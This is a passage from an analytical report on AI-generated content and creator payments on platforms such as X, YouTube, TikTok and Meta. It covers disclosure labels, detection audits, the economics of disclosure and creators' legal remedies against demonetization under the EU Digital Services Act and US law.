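Bier did describe one large case, in which X found a man in Pakistan managing 31 accounts that posted AI war videos, according to The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*. All the accounts had been hacked, and their names were changed to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on February 27. If the accounts earned equal amounts, suspending one for 90 days would have cost the man about 3% of the income. The penalty matters little to an operator like this unless X links the accounts, as Google's system for detecting clusters of spam channels does.

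Meta left up a similar war video, which showed apparent damage to buildings in Haifa during the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, with the words "Live now - Haifa". Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) records that the company found no violation of its misinformation policy, although the video appeared to be one that fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, later asked for separate rules to help users reliably recognize AI content. Meta's December 2026 rule partly meets this request, since creators who leave out a label risk losing recommendations.

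### X starts again

X's larger problem was paying people for other people's work. Its revenue-sharing program, launched in July 2023, was open to Premium subscribers with 500 verified followers and 5 million impressions in three months, according to *X creates a new revenue model for creators* (Mercante, 2026). Participants could earn money by repeating someone else's posts, compiling news or provoking arguments.

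In July 2026 X removed about 4,000 creators from its payment program in a drive against stolen content, according to Qué!'s *X expulsa a 4.000 creadores de su programa de pagos* (2026). Сизов's *X розправляється з творцями, що крадуть контент* (2026) reported that the company said it had found 1.5 million stolen posts in its latest payment cycle and would redirect more than $1 million to the original creators. If the money relates to the same posts, each had earned about 67 cents on average. X removed these creators for copying, so the removals aren't evidence that its rule on AI war videos was working.

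Weeks later X decided to close the program. Allegra Jacchia, who runs its creator products, called the incentives "misaligned", according to Pavithran's *New rules revealed*. Under the replacement, creators apply and X reviews each application. Creators need 500,000 impressions from verified users on the main timeline in 90 days, not counting replies. Pavithran gave the requirement as 5 million organic impressions, but X's own page lists 500,000.

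X now pays only for unique views by Premium subscribers on that timeline, and a post with a helpful Community Note earns nothing. Payment therefore depends less on total traffic than before, but an original post that makes people angry can still get many qualifying views.

### Why a few dollars are enough

In a post quoted by ThePrint, Bier said the people behind the war videos were "just broke people trying to scalp creator rev[enue] share". That financial motive is plausible because platforms pay for audiences, and a producer in a low-wage country can reach the same American viewers as one in Ohio.

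Suppose a video takes h hours to make, the producer could earn w dollars an hour elsewhere, and the platform pays r dollars per thousand views. If there are no other costs, the video is worth making once it gets more than

1,000 × h × w ÷ r

views. Garilao, the AI video maker from the section on YouTube, could otherwise expect a job paying less than $9,000 a year, or under $4.50 an hour over 2,000 working hours. A video that took him two hours would need at most 9,000 views to match it, at an assumed $1 per thousand. Someone who could earn $25 an hour would need 50,000.

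Halving the rate would double the number of views each producer needs. Garilao would then need 18,000, still far fewer than the better-paid producer needed before the cut. Lower bonuses may therefore drive out producers in rich countries first. They would also hurt careful human creators more than people with image generators, because careful work has a larger h.

The calculation leaves out failed videos, software and the months it can take to qualify for payment. 張 describes one creator who waited seven months for approval of a second Facebook account and was still waiting after eight months for a third. Meta also requires bank and tax details from the same eligible country. X requires a paid subscription and won't send a payout below $30. An operator with many accounts can meet these conditions more easily by spreading the effort across them and waiting for one to succeed.

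Eligibility also depends on location. X's current terms list India, Bangladesh, Kenya, the Philippines and Vietnam as eligible countries, but not Pakistan, so someone in Pakistan who wants to be paid by X has a reason to use an account registered elsewhere. This might help explain the use of hacked accounts, although their existing followers could be another reason.

Evidence on where producers live still comes mostly from individual cases. Silverman and Mantzarlis mention an investigation of 20 Facebook Pages with American themes whose managers were in countries such as Sri Lanka, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Romania and Finland. Finland is a rich country, so low wages can't fully explain where producers live. These cases also don't show what share of AI content comes from any particular country, because investigators tend to look for foreign Pages that pretend to be American.

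### Are the bonuses to blame?

Critics of bonuses argue that they encourage the content they reward, and X's own executives largely agree. Bier said that nearly all the accounts posting fake war videos were trying to game monetization and had no apparent political motive. His statement is somewhat credible because it reflects badly on X, which was making the payments. However, it also makes suspending payment sound like a sufficient remedy.

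The other view is that recommendation systems create the supply of AI content by giving strange or alarming images an enormous audience, and producers then find a way to profit. The Facebook Pages DiResta and Goldstein studied fit this view well, since many sought money or personal details outside Facebook. Researchers told Chopra and colleagues that a vast number of the X users spreading AI content weren't in the revenue program. The same report cites more than two dozen Premium accounts belonging to Iranian officials and state media, who presumably cared more about influence than a payout.

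A simple way to combine the two is to write a producer's income from a post as

N × (r + a),

where N is the number of views, r the platform's payment per view, and a whatever the producer makes from each view elsewhere, through scams, ads on a website or sales. Ending the bonus sets r to zero but leaves N × a. Reducing recommendations lowers N, and with it both kinds of income. If r and a are each a tenth of a cent, a post with a million views brings in $2,000. Ending the bonus halves that, while cutting its views by 90% leaves only $200.

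Recommendations therefore seem to be the more general cause, and restricting reach seems to be the stronger remedy. Bonuses still matter a great deal to people who have nothing to sell. Without them, operators who post AI war videos but don't run scams would have to find another source of income, and some wouldn't bother. The two causes are also hard to separate on X, because the subscription creators need to get paid makes their posts more visible.

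A better test would compare similar producers who can and can't join a bonus program. If bonuses were the main cause, people in excluded countries should make much less AI content for X than people in comparable eligible countries. Borrowed and hacked accounts would make the comparison less accurate, but the platforms could correct for some of them using their login and payment records.

Meta and X also have a reason not to make their programs too strict, since both want more creators. Facebook lowered its monetization threshold in June 2026 (Shah, 2026, *Facebook lowers monetization threshold for new creators*). Three months earlier, it had opened a faster route for people with at least 20,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. A producer who built such a following with AI videos could also use this route, unless Meta objects to the videos.

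## YouTube's AI label, and how often creators disclose

YouTube has required creators to label realistic AI video since 2024, and it promises that a label won't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. Yet audits from 2025 and 2026 found that a large share of the AI videos on YouTube and its rivals had no label. Creators may leave labels off partly because viewers react badly to them and partly because platforms often fail to notice when one is missing.

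### What creators must declare

YouTube's test is realism, so the amount of AI in a video matters much less than how it looks. Under the October 2026 version of the rule, YouTube requires disclosure when a creator uses AI to:

- make a real person seem to say or do something they didn't
- alter footage of a real place or event
- generate a realistic scene that never happened
- create music, if the music is the video's main focus

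YouTube requires a label on an AI-generated video of a tornado approaching a real city, but not on one of a person riding a unicorn. Creators also don't have to disclose AI-written scripts, captions, thumbnails, beauty filters or clones of their own voices. A channel could use an AI-written script, narrated in the owner's cloned voice over ordinary footage, without a label. Gao and colleagues found that DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv, which host creative work, base their disclosure rules on authorship instead.

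The label is a poor guide to whether a video can earn money. Videos featuring Dr. Mira, the invented AI physician from the section on YouTube's payment rules, need a label but can't earn ad revenue even with one. The animated lighthouse series can earn money, and its pictures don't need a label.

YouTube narrowed its disclosure rule during 2026. In April, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* covered realistic fakes made with any tool. The October version covers only those made with AI, so a convincing fake made by hand in editing software no longer clearly needs a label. YouTube also removed cloning another person's voice from its list of examples, although the main rule would still cover a clone that makes a real person appear to say something they didn't say.

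### Where the label appears, and who adds it

At first most viewers would never have seen the label, because they had to expand the video's description to find it. Only videos on sensitive subjects such as health or elections carried a more prominent label. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) found the prominent label on just 25 of 6,039 Shorts with AI hashtags.

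In May 2026 YouTube moved its AI label for realistic content to directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. Disclosures for animated or unrealistic videos stay in the description. *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October YouTube also began putting an "AI" label on songs that its systems classify as made primarily with generative AI.

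The May update also introduced automatic labels for ordinary videos. If a creator doesn't say whether they used AI and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic use of it, YouTube adds the label. Creators can usually remove it by answering "No" to the AI question in YouTube Studio. They can't if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools, if a human reviewer applied the label, or if the file contains a certain kind of provenance data, described below. This lets people correct the label when YouTube has mislabeled their human-made work, but dishonest creators can also use it to remove accurate labels.

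YouTube's 2024 announcement, *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, deferred penalties. PPC Land reports that mandatory enforcement began on May 21, 2025. YouTube now warns that it may remove content from creators who "consistently" fail to disclose, or suspend them from the Partner Program. It doesn't say how many omissions that takes, but a single one appears to result in a label at most.

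### Does disclosure reduce earnings?

YouTube's promise covers only the company's own actions. PPC Land points out that YouTube's recommendation system responds to what viewers skip, watch and like, so YouTube will recommend labeled videos less if viewers avoid them.

The promise has also become doubtful for music, because YouTube is excluding fully AI-generated songs from subscription payouts and reportedly uses producers' own disclosures to help find them. A producer who discloses such a song may therefore give YouTube the evidence it needs to stop part of the song's income. The October promise predates the exclusion, and YouTube could point out that the rule applies to fully AI-generated songs with or without a disclosure. But a producer who stays silent might still get paid.

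### How provenance data gets lost

Platforms would depend less on creators' honesty if every AI-made file carried a record of its origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, oversees a standard meant to provide such records, called Content Credentials. A company whose tool generates a video attaches a cryptographically signed record of how the video was made. Editing the record later breaks the signature, so tampering is easy to detect, but someone can still delete the whole record.

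The record is part of the file's metadata, stored alongside the picture, and is often deleted by default. When someone uploads a video, the platform usually creates compressed copies for different screens and connection speeds, and these copies contain the record only if the platform deliberately carries it over. Fast Company Middle East notes that social networks often strip it out. A screen recording also loses it, because the recording is a new file.

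A platform can read the record before removing it, so it can still label the original post. Andy Parsons, who works on the standard at Adobe, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Removing the record does more damage when someone downloads a clip and posts it elsewhere, because the second platform has no record to read.

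Even an intact record may not lead to a label. In March 2026, YouTube carried over AI disclosures only from version 2.1 or later of the standard, and only if the record indicated that AI made the entire video. A video that combined AI clips with real footage might not have received a label this way.

Invisible watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, tend to last longer because they are part of the image itself. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues posted AI files on four platforms, then downloaded them and found most of the original signals gone. The exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect.

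### What platforms notice when the uploader keeps quiet

Several audits have tested platforms by posting AI content without declaring it. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it with default settings. All eight platforms stripped the credentials, and only YouTube disclosed anything. Its notice didn't mention AI, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it.

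Indicator ran a larger test the same month and repeated it in March 2026 with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ten generators in September 2026.

| Test | Uploads | Share labeled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 33% overall; 55% on Pinterest, the best |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% of images on Instagram |
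| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on 4 platforms | 61% overall; 82% on Instagram, 63% on YouTube, 59% on TikTok, 41% on X |

Platforms have probably improved, since all except Instagram did better in Indicator's second test than in its first. Instagram's jump to 82% in September is harder to interpret because the researchers used different generators and only 17 files there. YouTube's 63% represents five out of eight videos.

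The failures were also inconsistent. In March, YouTube correctly labeled all the OpenAI content that Indicator posted, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. In September, it failed to label a video from OpenAI that carried machine-readable signals but labeled one from Luma that had only a visible watermark.

These tests probably overstate how often platforms catch people trying to hide AI use. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files still carried machine-readable signals when the researchers uploaded them. A producer who wants to avoid a label can remove the metadata first or use a generator that never adds any.

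### How often real posts carry a label

Labels on sampled posts can come from creators' disclosures or platforms' detection. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the research group AI Forensics reported that 58% of the AI content in its first TikTok sample had no label, as did 41% in its second. Almost all the labels came from creators, and the group found only one that TikTok itself had applied.

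Kuipers collected 12,315 short videos with AI hashtags and found labels on 52% of the YouTube Shorts and 37% of the TikToks. She and a second researcher then compared a sample of the videos with each platform's rules. The final sample had 308 videos from each platform, half of them labeled.

| Checked against the platform's rules | YouTube Shorts | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled, and needed it | 49 | 151 |
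| Labeled, but didn't need it | 105 | 3 |
| Unlabeled, but needed a label | 29 | 74 |
| Unlabeled, and didn't need one | 125 | 80 |

These counts imply that, across all the videos she collected, about 65% of the Shorts that needed a label had one, compared with about 54% of the TikToks. The rates across each platform as a whole may well be lower, because people who add a hashtag such as #aiart are already telling viewers about the AI and have little reason to avoid the label.

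Creators probably added many of the 105 unnecessary labels on YouTube themselves, which would mean that many people disclosed AI use when they didn't have to. YouTube doesn't show who applied a label, but it didn't start its broad automatic detection until 2026.

Rijsbosch and colleagues looked at content that is more likely to mislead. In August 2026 they collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, mostly by searching for words such as "war" and "flood", and examined 500 of them by hand. Among the posts from those searches they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic content that could pass as authentic. Of these, 14 (33%) had one of the platform's AI labels, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly range from about 20% to 48%. They also counted a post as synthetic only when they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing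 fakes.

By then platforms were applying many more labels themselves. Creators had added 37% of the AI labels on TikTok and 42% on Instagram. Labels were also much more common on YouTube videos uploaded from July 2026 onward, possibly because YouTube had introduced a detection system in May.

### What people say about labeled content

Most experiments on disclosure ask people what they think of a work or its maker. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI in social media feeds, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Creators who disclose in the hope of being credited for honesty may therefore lose trust, but the finding doesn't show how much income they would lose.

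Studies of text found that a label can change what readers think of a message without changing its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as drug imports or payment for college athletes. Researchers told some that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The AI label didn't make the argument less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) likewise found limited effects beyond lower perceived accuracy. Readers may be less forgiving of AI use in fiction and poetry, where the writer matters more. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, lists a study by Raj, Berg and Seamans that found a persistent bias against creative work whose makers disclosed using AI.

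Results for social media posts conflict. Sørensen, writing for Copenhagen Business School, describes a study in which people were less willing to like or share posts labeled as AI-made, especially emotional ones. But Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* summarizes an experiment on short videos in which disclosure raised engagement while lowering viewers' opinion of the quality. Curiosity might explain the difference. If so, the gain in engagement should fade as labels become common.

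The label's wording may matter too. In two experiments with 760 participants, Gong, Peng and colleagues found that ambiguous labels made people more likely to avoid content (*The paradox of AI content labeling*, 2026). YouTube's old phrase, "altered or synthetic content", was arguably ambiguous.

### What happened to likes, views and sales

In the largest field study, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) combined data on more than 1.1 million TikTok posts from 8,650 accounts with eight experiments. They found that posts disclosed as AI got 7 to 8% fewer likes, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. People thought the creators had put in less effort and felt less connected to them. The penalty disappeared when people believed the AI tool took skill to use, so a creator who spends weeks on an AI-assisted film may be able to avoid it by explaining the work.

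Two smaller field studies found little or no penalty for labeling AI content. AI Forensics found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled AI content on TikTok. In Kuipers's data, labeled videos got slightly fewer likes per view but tended to have more views, though the difference in views was negligible on YouTube and small on TikTok.

Neither study isolates the effect of the label, because the labeled and unlabeled videos came from different creators. Experienced creators, who have larger audiences, may be more likely to know the disclosure rules. The estimate by Carney and colleagues is more useful because their experiments could hold the post constant and vary only the disclosure. However, it measures likes, while YouTube's payments to creators depend on ads, which in turn depend on views.

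Comparing the sales of declared and undeclared AI novels could settle the matter for books, but outsiders can't do this because Amazon keeps authors' declarations private. Survey evidence suggests that listeners want labels on songs, but that doesn't mean they would refuse to play a labeled one.

### When disclosing pays

Suppose a producer cares only about money and has to decide whether to disclose. Let D be the income from a work if they disclose, H the income if they hide the AI use and get away with it, d the chance that the platform catches them, and F an added penalty. If being caught also means losing H, disclosure pays when

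D > (1 − d) × H − d × F,

which is the same as

d > (H − D) ÷ (H + F).

On a service that pays nothing for disclosed AI songs, D is zero. If a song would earn $6 with its AI origin hidden and the penalty for being caught is $10, the producer should disclose only if the chance of being caught is above 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5%. Without a penalty, hiding earns more on average unless detection is certain.

| Effect of disclosure | D | Detection rate needed if F = 0 | Detection rate needed if F = $10 |
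|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | Any above zero | Any above zero |
| Audience shrinks by 7% | $5.58 | 7% | 2.6% |
| Recommendations end, and with them 60% of plays | $2.40 | 60% | 22.5% |
| Payment ends | $0 | 100% | 37.5% |

The second row treats the loss of likes on TikTok as a loss of income, which is only a rough guess. The third uses the invented 60% share from the section on Spotify and its AI personas. A platform that keeps paying for disclosed work can therefore encourage honesty with a mediocre detector, while one that stops paying needs a detector about 14 times as good in this example, or much heavier penalties.

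YouTube's rule for ordinary videos differs from the formula in one way. A creator caught once usually just gets the label, so the video goes on earning D. Hiding then pays as long as the expected penalty F is below

(1 − d) × (H − D) ÷ d.

With a 42-cent loss from the label and a detection rate of 63%, as in the September test, a penalty worth about 25 cents is enough to make disclosure the better choice. If the detection rate is 5%, the penalty has to be worth about $8. For a large channel, even a small chance of suspension from the Partner Program could cost more than that, but a new channel that earns nothing yet has no income to lose.

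### Does the formula match what producers do?

Some of the evidence is consistent with the idea that creators disclose AI use more readily when doing so doesn't threaten their income. Spotify doesn't cut royalties for songs with AI credits, and it receives large numbers of these voluntary credits. On YouTube, creators had little to lose by adding labels, and some added them unnecessarily. Michael Smith's representatives, by contrast, denied in writing that his songs were AI-generated when an admission could have endangered his income. However, Smith ran thousands of bots, so he is not a typical producer.

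The many unlabeled videos on TikTok and YouTube are harder to explain, because both platforms can pay for AI videos that carry a label. Low detection rates are one possible explanation. In Kuipers's data, TikTok itself had labeled 1.5% of all videos, while roughly 30% needed a label and had none. This suggests that TikTok caught only about one in twenty of the videos whose creators hadn't disclosed their use of AI, which is below the 7% in the table.

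But creators would have gained little by hiding their use of AI. At a 5% detection rate, a creator could expect $5.70 from a $6 video by hiding it and $5.58 by disclosing it, and few people would break a rule for 12 cents. It seems more likely that many creators didn't know the rule, forgot the setting, or assumed that a label would hurt them far more than it does. If that is right, a reminder during upload might increase disclosure as much as a better detector would.

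There was little early sign that X's suspension rule for undisclosed AI war videos increased disclosure. The rule combined a heavy penalty with possible payment for disclosed videos, so even a modest chance of being caught should have led creators to disclose. But many of the people posting AI war content were not being paid by X, so they had no payment to lose.

Wider use of labels may also make hiding more attractive. Viewers who come to expect a label on AI content may take an unlabeled fake for a real recording, which would raise H. *Implied Authenticity Effect*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports a survey experiment with 877 people in Germany, designed partly to test for this effect. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite it among several studies that raise doubts about labels, including the possibility that people believe misleading AI content more readily when it has no label.

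YouTube's new music rule could test the formula better than any of these comparisons. It lowers D for fully AI-generated songs but leaves it unchanged for most AI videos. If money drives disclosure, the share of AI songs that producers declare should fall after December 2026, while the share for videos stays about the same. The drop should be largest for songs that earn most of their money from subscribers. YouTube could check this because it records how each creator answered the AI question and what its own systems detected.

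## What creators can do when a platform cuts their pay

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, gives creators in the European Union who lose monetization the right to an explanation, a free complaint to the platform and an outside review. The law treats cutting someone's payments as a moderation decision, much like deleting a video. Platforms don't have to follow the outside reviewers' decisions, though, and the published figures don't show how often creators have recovered ad revenue this way. In the United States, a creator usually has only the rights granted by the platform's contract.

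### Which payment cuts the law covers

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the Council of the EU's published text, requires hosting services to give reasons for any "suspension, termination or other restriction of monetary payments". The duty applies when a platform restricts payments because content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Those terms can span several documents, so they should include YouTube's monetization policies. A general fall in advertising rates would not trigger the duty, and a change to the recommendation system that happens to hurt one channel probably would not either.

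The Act makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which a platform can restrict without explaining why. This could cover a network of AI channels that a platform considers spam. It shouldn't cover a channel that is repetitive but not deceptive.

The Act applies less clearly to musicians than to video makers. Most musicians reach Spotify or Tidal through a distributor, and it is unclear whether a service that streams a licensed catalog "hosts" their songs in the Act's sense. The Act applies more clearly to SoundCloud, where musicians can upload their own tracks. SoundCloud's *European Union Digital Services Act (DSA) Resolution Options* tells users they may be able to take decisions under its monetization terms to an outside body.

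The Act protects users who are established or located in the EU, so it does little for many of the low-wage producers described earlier, even if Europeans watch their videos.

### One channel's first email

Suppose the creator of the lighthouse series, the invented AI animation from the YouTube section, lives in Lisbon and earns €1,500 a month from ads. YouTube suspends her channel from the Partner Program for "generic or repetitive content" and tells her by email.

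Under Article 17, the email must identify the rule, explain why her videos break it and give the facts behind the decision. It must also say whether software found the videos or made the decision, and tell her how to challenge it. A useful explanation would say that most of her ten most viewed episodes end with the sisters saving a sinking boat. She could then point to her other episodes or write new plots. If the email only quotes the policy, she can't tell whether the problem was the storms, the narration or the look of the animation.

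GFF's *Complaint against Google Ireland Limited* alleges that YouTube regularly sends the second kind of explanation. GFF, a German civil rights group, filed the complaint with Ireland's media regulator on behalf of a YouTube user in Dublin. The complaint cites decisions on hate speech, harassment and other subjects in which YouTube described the policy in general terms, then repeated the same text in the field for the facts of the case. None of GFF's examples is a demonetization, and its evidence comes from a public database, so the emails to users might have said more. But other users have similar complaints. heise online's *DSA Report* says that Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible DSA violations in 2025, mainly about poor justifications for account suspensions and a lack of transparency about removals.

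### The complaint and the outside review

The lighthouse creator can next complain to YouTube under Article 20 of the Act. She has at least six months to do so, and it's free. By comparison, YouTube gives some channels seven days to appeal before a suspension takes effect. If she shows that the videos comply, YouTube must restore her monetization without undue delay. YouTube can't leave the decision entirely to software, but the Act doesn't say how long a person must spend on it.

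If YouTube rejects the complaint, she can choose a dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified under Article 21. The service is free or nearly free for her, and YouTube pays the fees if she wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case.

Creators may have trouble finding a dispute body that handles lost pay. Gradoni and Ortolani's *Applicable Law in Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement* includes demonetization among the disputes that Article 21 covers, but a certified body can limit its own scope. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) encourages creators who have lost monetization to use dispute bodies. Yet it lists only disputes over removed content, suspended accounts, material that a platform left up and, since March 2026, restrictions such as warning screens and demotion. Because loss of payment isn't on the list, a creator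 should ask whether the body accepts such disputes before applying.

She also has to persuade the body that YouTube was wrong, and it isn't settled which standard the body should use. Gradoni and Ortolani discuss whether these bodies should apply the platform's terms, contract law or human rights, and lean toward human rights. The choice could decide her case. YouTube's rule covers videos that "may feel repetitive to viewers", and a reviewer who applies only that wording will find it hard to conclude that 40 storm rescues fall outside it. Her better argument is probably Article 14, which requires platforms to enforce their terms proportionately. She could argue that YouTube should have stopped ads on the storm episodes and kept them on the rest of the channel.

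*Two Bans, a Channel and DSA* (2026), by the law firm LexSofia, describes a case the firm won with a similar argument. YouTube had twice blocked a channel about card tournaments for "harmful or dangerous content" and rejected the appeals without giving reasons. Google objected that the owner didn't live in the EU, but the dispute body rejected this. It then found no evidence of harmful content in the case file and called blocking the whole channel manifestly disproportionate. The case concerned a blocked channel rather than lost ad revenue.

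The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average, and the lighthouse creator would lose about €3,250 in that time. YouTube lets suspended channels reapply after 90 days, so she might be able to reapply before the complaint and the review are both over. Even if she won, the decision wouldn't oblige YouTube to pay her the lost income, so she would have to sue for it. Users can go to court at any time, according to *How can I dispute a platform decision?*, guidance from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

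### How often users win, and what they get

According to Stieffatre's *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years*, users contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and 30% of those were overturned. Dispute bodies handle far fewer cases and side with users more often. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work.

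| Decisions counted | Share that went the user's way |
|---|---|
| All contested decisions over two years | 30% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, when it could review the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions it could review | 35% |
| User Rights, all concluded cases | 84.4% |
| User Rights, cases with a substantive legal review | 72.1% |

These figures don't measure how often moderation is wrong in general, because people mostly contest decisions they think are wrong. The 84.4% also includes many cases that users won because the platform sent nothing. Of the cases where User Rights needed to see restricted content, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user. The Appeals Centre made 72% of its decisions by default for the same reason. A default win doesn't establish that the content followed the rules, so a platform can easily justify ignoring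 the decision.

Whether platforms comply depends heavily on the company. Users who went to User Rights got the result they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and 53% of LinkedIn cases, but in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta. These figures include cases in which the platform reversed its decision before User Rights ruled.

YouTube's record is harder to judge. Columbia Gorge News reported in October 2025 that YouTube had sent the Appeals Centre no content, so the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. YouTube replied that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. YouTube and the Centre have since agreed on a way to share data. The Centre's latest report covers 227 YouTube disputes in which it reviewed the content, and it overturned YouTube's decision in 53% of them. But all 227 came from people who wanted something taken down, so the overturn rate doesn't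 show a creator's chances of getting money back.

The Appeals Centre decided one dispute under TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. In March 2026 a media development group complained about a video in which someone had given a newsreader an artificial voice matched to their lips. The Centre found that the video broke the policy, but the video was still online in mid-April.

### What the public database shows about payment

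The DSA requires platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. In August 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.71 billion statements from 365 platforms over 180 days. The three most common restrictions were disabling access to content, removing it, and "other". The page gave no figure for payment cuts.

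A reported 42% of all decisions were fully automated, but this figure is a poor guide to demonetization. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an independent recount, marketplaces dominate the totals, and Google Shopping alone reports hundreds of millions of product removals a month. The recount sorts decisions by platform, category, ground, automation and source, but none of these breakdowns isolates payment cuts.

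The grounds for these decisions aren't much clearer. The most common violation in the database is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", a category that could easily include demonetizations for generic AI content. GFF cites an analysis that found 43.5% of YouTube's decisions in the last three months of 2024 were for a general violation of platform rules.

Anyone who wants to count payment cuts has to work with the raw data. The European Commission's search page covers the last six months and displays only the first 10,000 results. At 3.71 billion statements in 180 days, platforms report that many decisions about every 42 seconds. Filters help, and researchers can use a separate data service, but the records themselves have problems:

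- Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements from eight social media platforms in late 2025 and found faults at every one. YouTube usually reported decisions within a day, while the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 at X.
- Earlier studies that they review found that X, Facebook and Instagram described much of their moderation as fully automated in their own reports but not in the database. The automated share therefore depends partly on which source one reads.
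- *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that platforms leave out many optional details that would make the entries more informative.
- The database holds what platforms sent to the Commission. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which graded 25 real statements from 25 platforms, did not examine the versions that users received, and neither can anyone else who relies on the database.

The advocacy group What To Fix wants the EU to make every platform publish how many monetization restrictions it imposes, broken down by violation and detection method. It cites Meta's transparency report for the first half of 2025 as a useful example.

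### Why American lawsuits have mostly failed

If the lighthouse creator lived in Ohio, no general federal law would entitle her to an explanation. She could sue, but creators who have sued have usually lost early in the case.

The best-known case is *Prager University v. Google* (2020). PragerU, a conservative nonprofit that makes short videos, sued after YouTube hid some of its videos from users who had chosen a restricted mode and stopped ads on others. It argued that YouTube had become a public forum and was violating PragerU's freedom of speech. A federal appeals court disagreed, because the First Amendment limits the government and YouTube is a private company, however many people use it. The court also rejected PragerU's false advertising claim because it considered YouTube's statements about free expression too general to be legally false.

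PragerU had also sued under California law in 2019, while its federal appeal was pending. In 2022 a state appeals court held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act barred those claims. Under this 1996 federal law, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. The law is best known for protecting platforms from lawsuits over what users post, but courts have also applied it to decisions to remove or restrict posts, since choosing what to carry is part of publishing.

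Section 230 doesn't block every contract claim. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case about scam ads, a federal appeals court allowed users to pursue a claim that Meta had broken its own promises. But platforms promise creators little. After the 2017 advertiser boycott, the makers of the YouTube channel Zombie Go Boom sued over their lost ad income, and a court dismissed the case because the contract did not oblige YouTube to run ads on their videos.

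Creators probably have a stronger claim to money they have already earned than to future payments. In 2018 Google agreed to pay $11 million to settle a lawsuit by website owners whose advertising accounts it had closed without paying out their earnings. The settlement set no legal precedent, but it suggests that platforms take a greater risk by withholding earned income than by stopping future payments.

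Creators who allege discrimination have struggled to get the evidence they need. In *Newman v. Google*, Black and Hispanic creators alleged that YouTube's software restricted their videos because of race. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023, mainly because the small set of videos they compared didn't plausibly show that race explained the difference in treatment. YouTube had data that could have tested the claim, but plaintiffs normally can't get a company's records until their case survives a motion to dismiss.

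### What the Supreme Court said about editorial choices

Some states have tried to give users more rights. Texas passed a law in 2021 that barred large platforms from censoring people for their viewpoints, and its definition of censorship included demonetization. Florida passed a law with a similar aim. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover.

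The majority nevertheless wrote that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, as YouTube does on its homepage. A state can't override those choices just to produce what it considers a better balance of views.

The Court did not decide whether refusing to share ad revenue is an editorial choice. A state could argue that it isn't, since viewers can still watch the same video. YouTube could reply that a magazine also expresses its judgment through the work it pays for. I expect YouTube's argument to be stronger for a rule about "creative, educational, or other value" than for a technical finding that a model made a song.

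In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. The same question would arise for a detector that decides which songs are "fully AI".

Both state laws also required platforms to explain individual decisions, which is the closest American counterpart to Article 17. The Court told the lower courts to consider whether this would unduly burden the platforms' own expression. Platforms can point to how many decisions they make, and the states can answer that the same companies already explain their decisions in Europe.

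No court in the United States or Europe appears to have decided whether a platform wrongly cut a creator's pay for using AI.

### Seeing the evidence without helping evaders

When a platform judges a song or channel "fully AI" or "generic", it may tell the producer only the verdict. Platforms have a serious reason to keep the rest secret, since people who know what gave them away can hide it next time. The strength of that reason depends on the kind of evidence.

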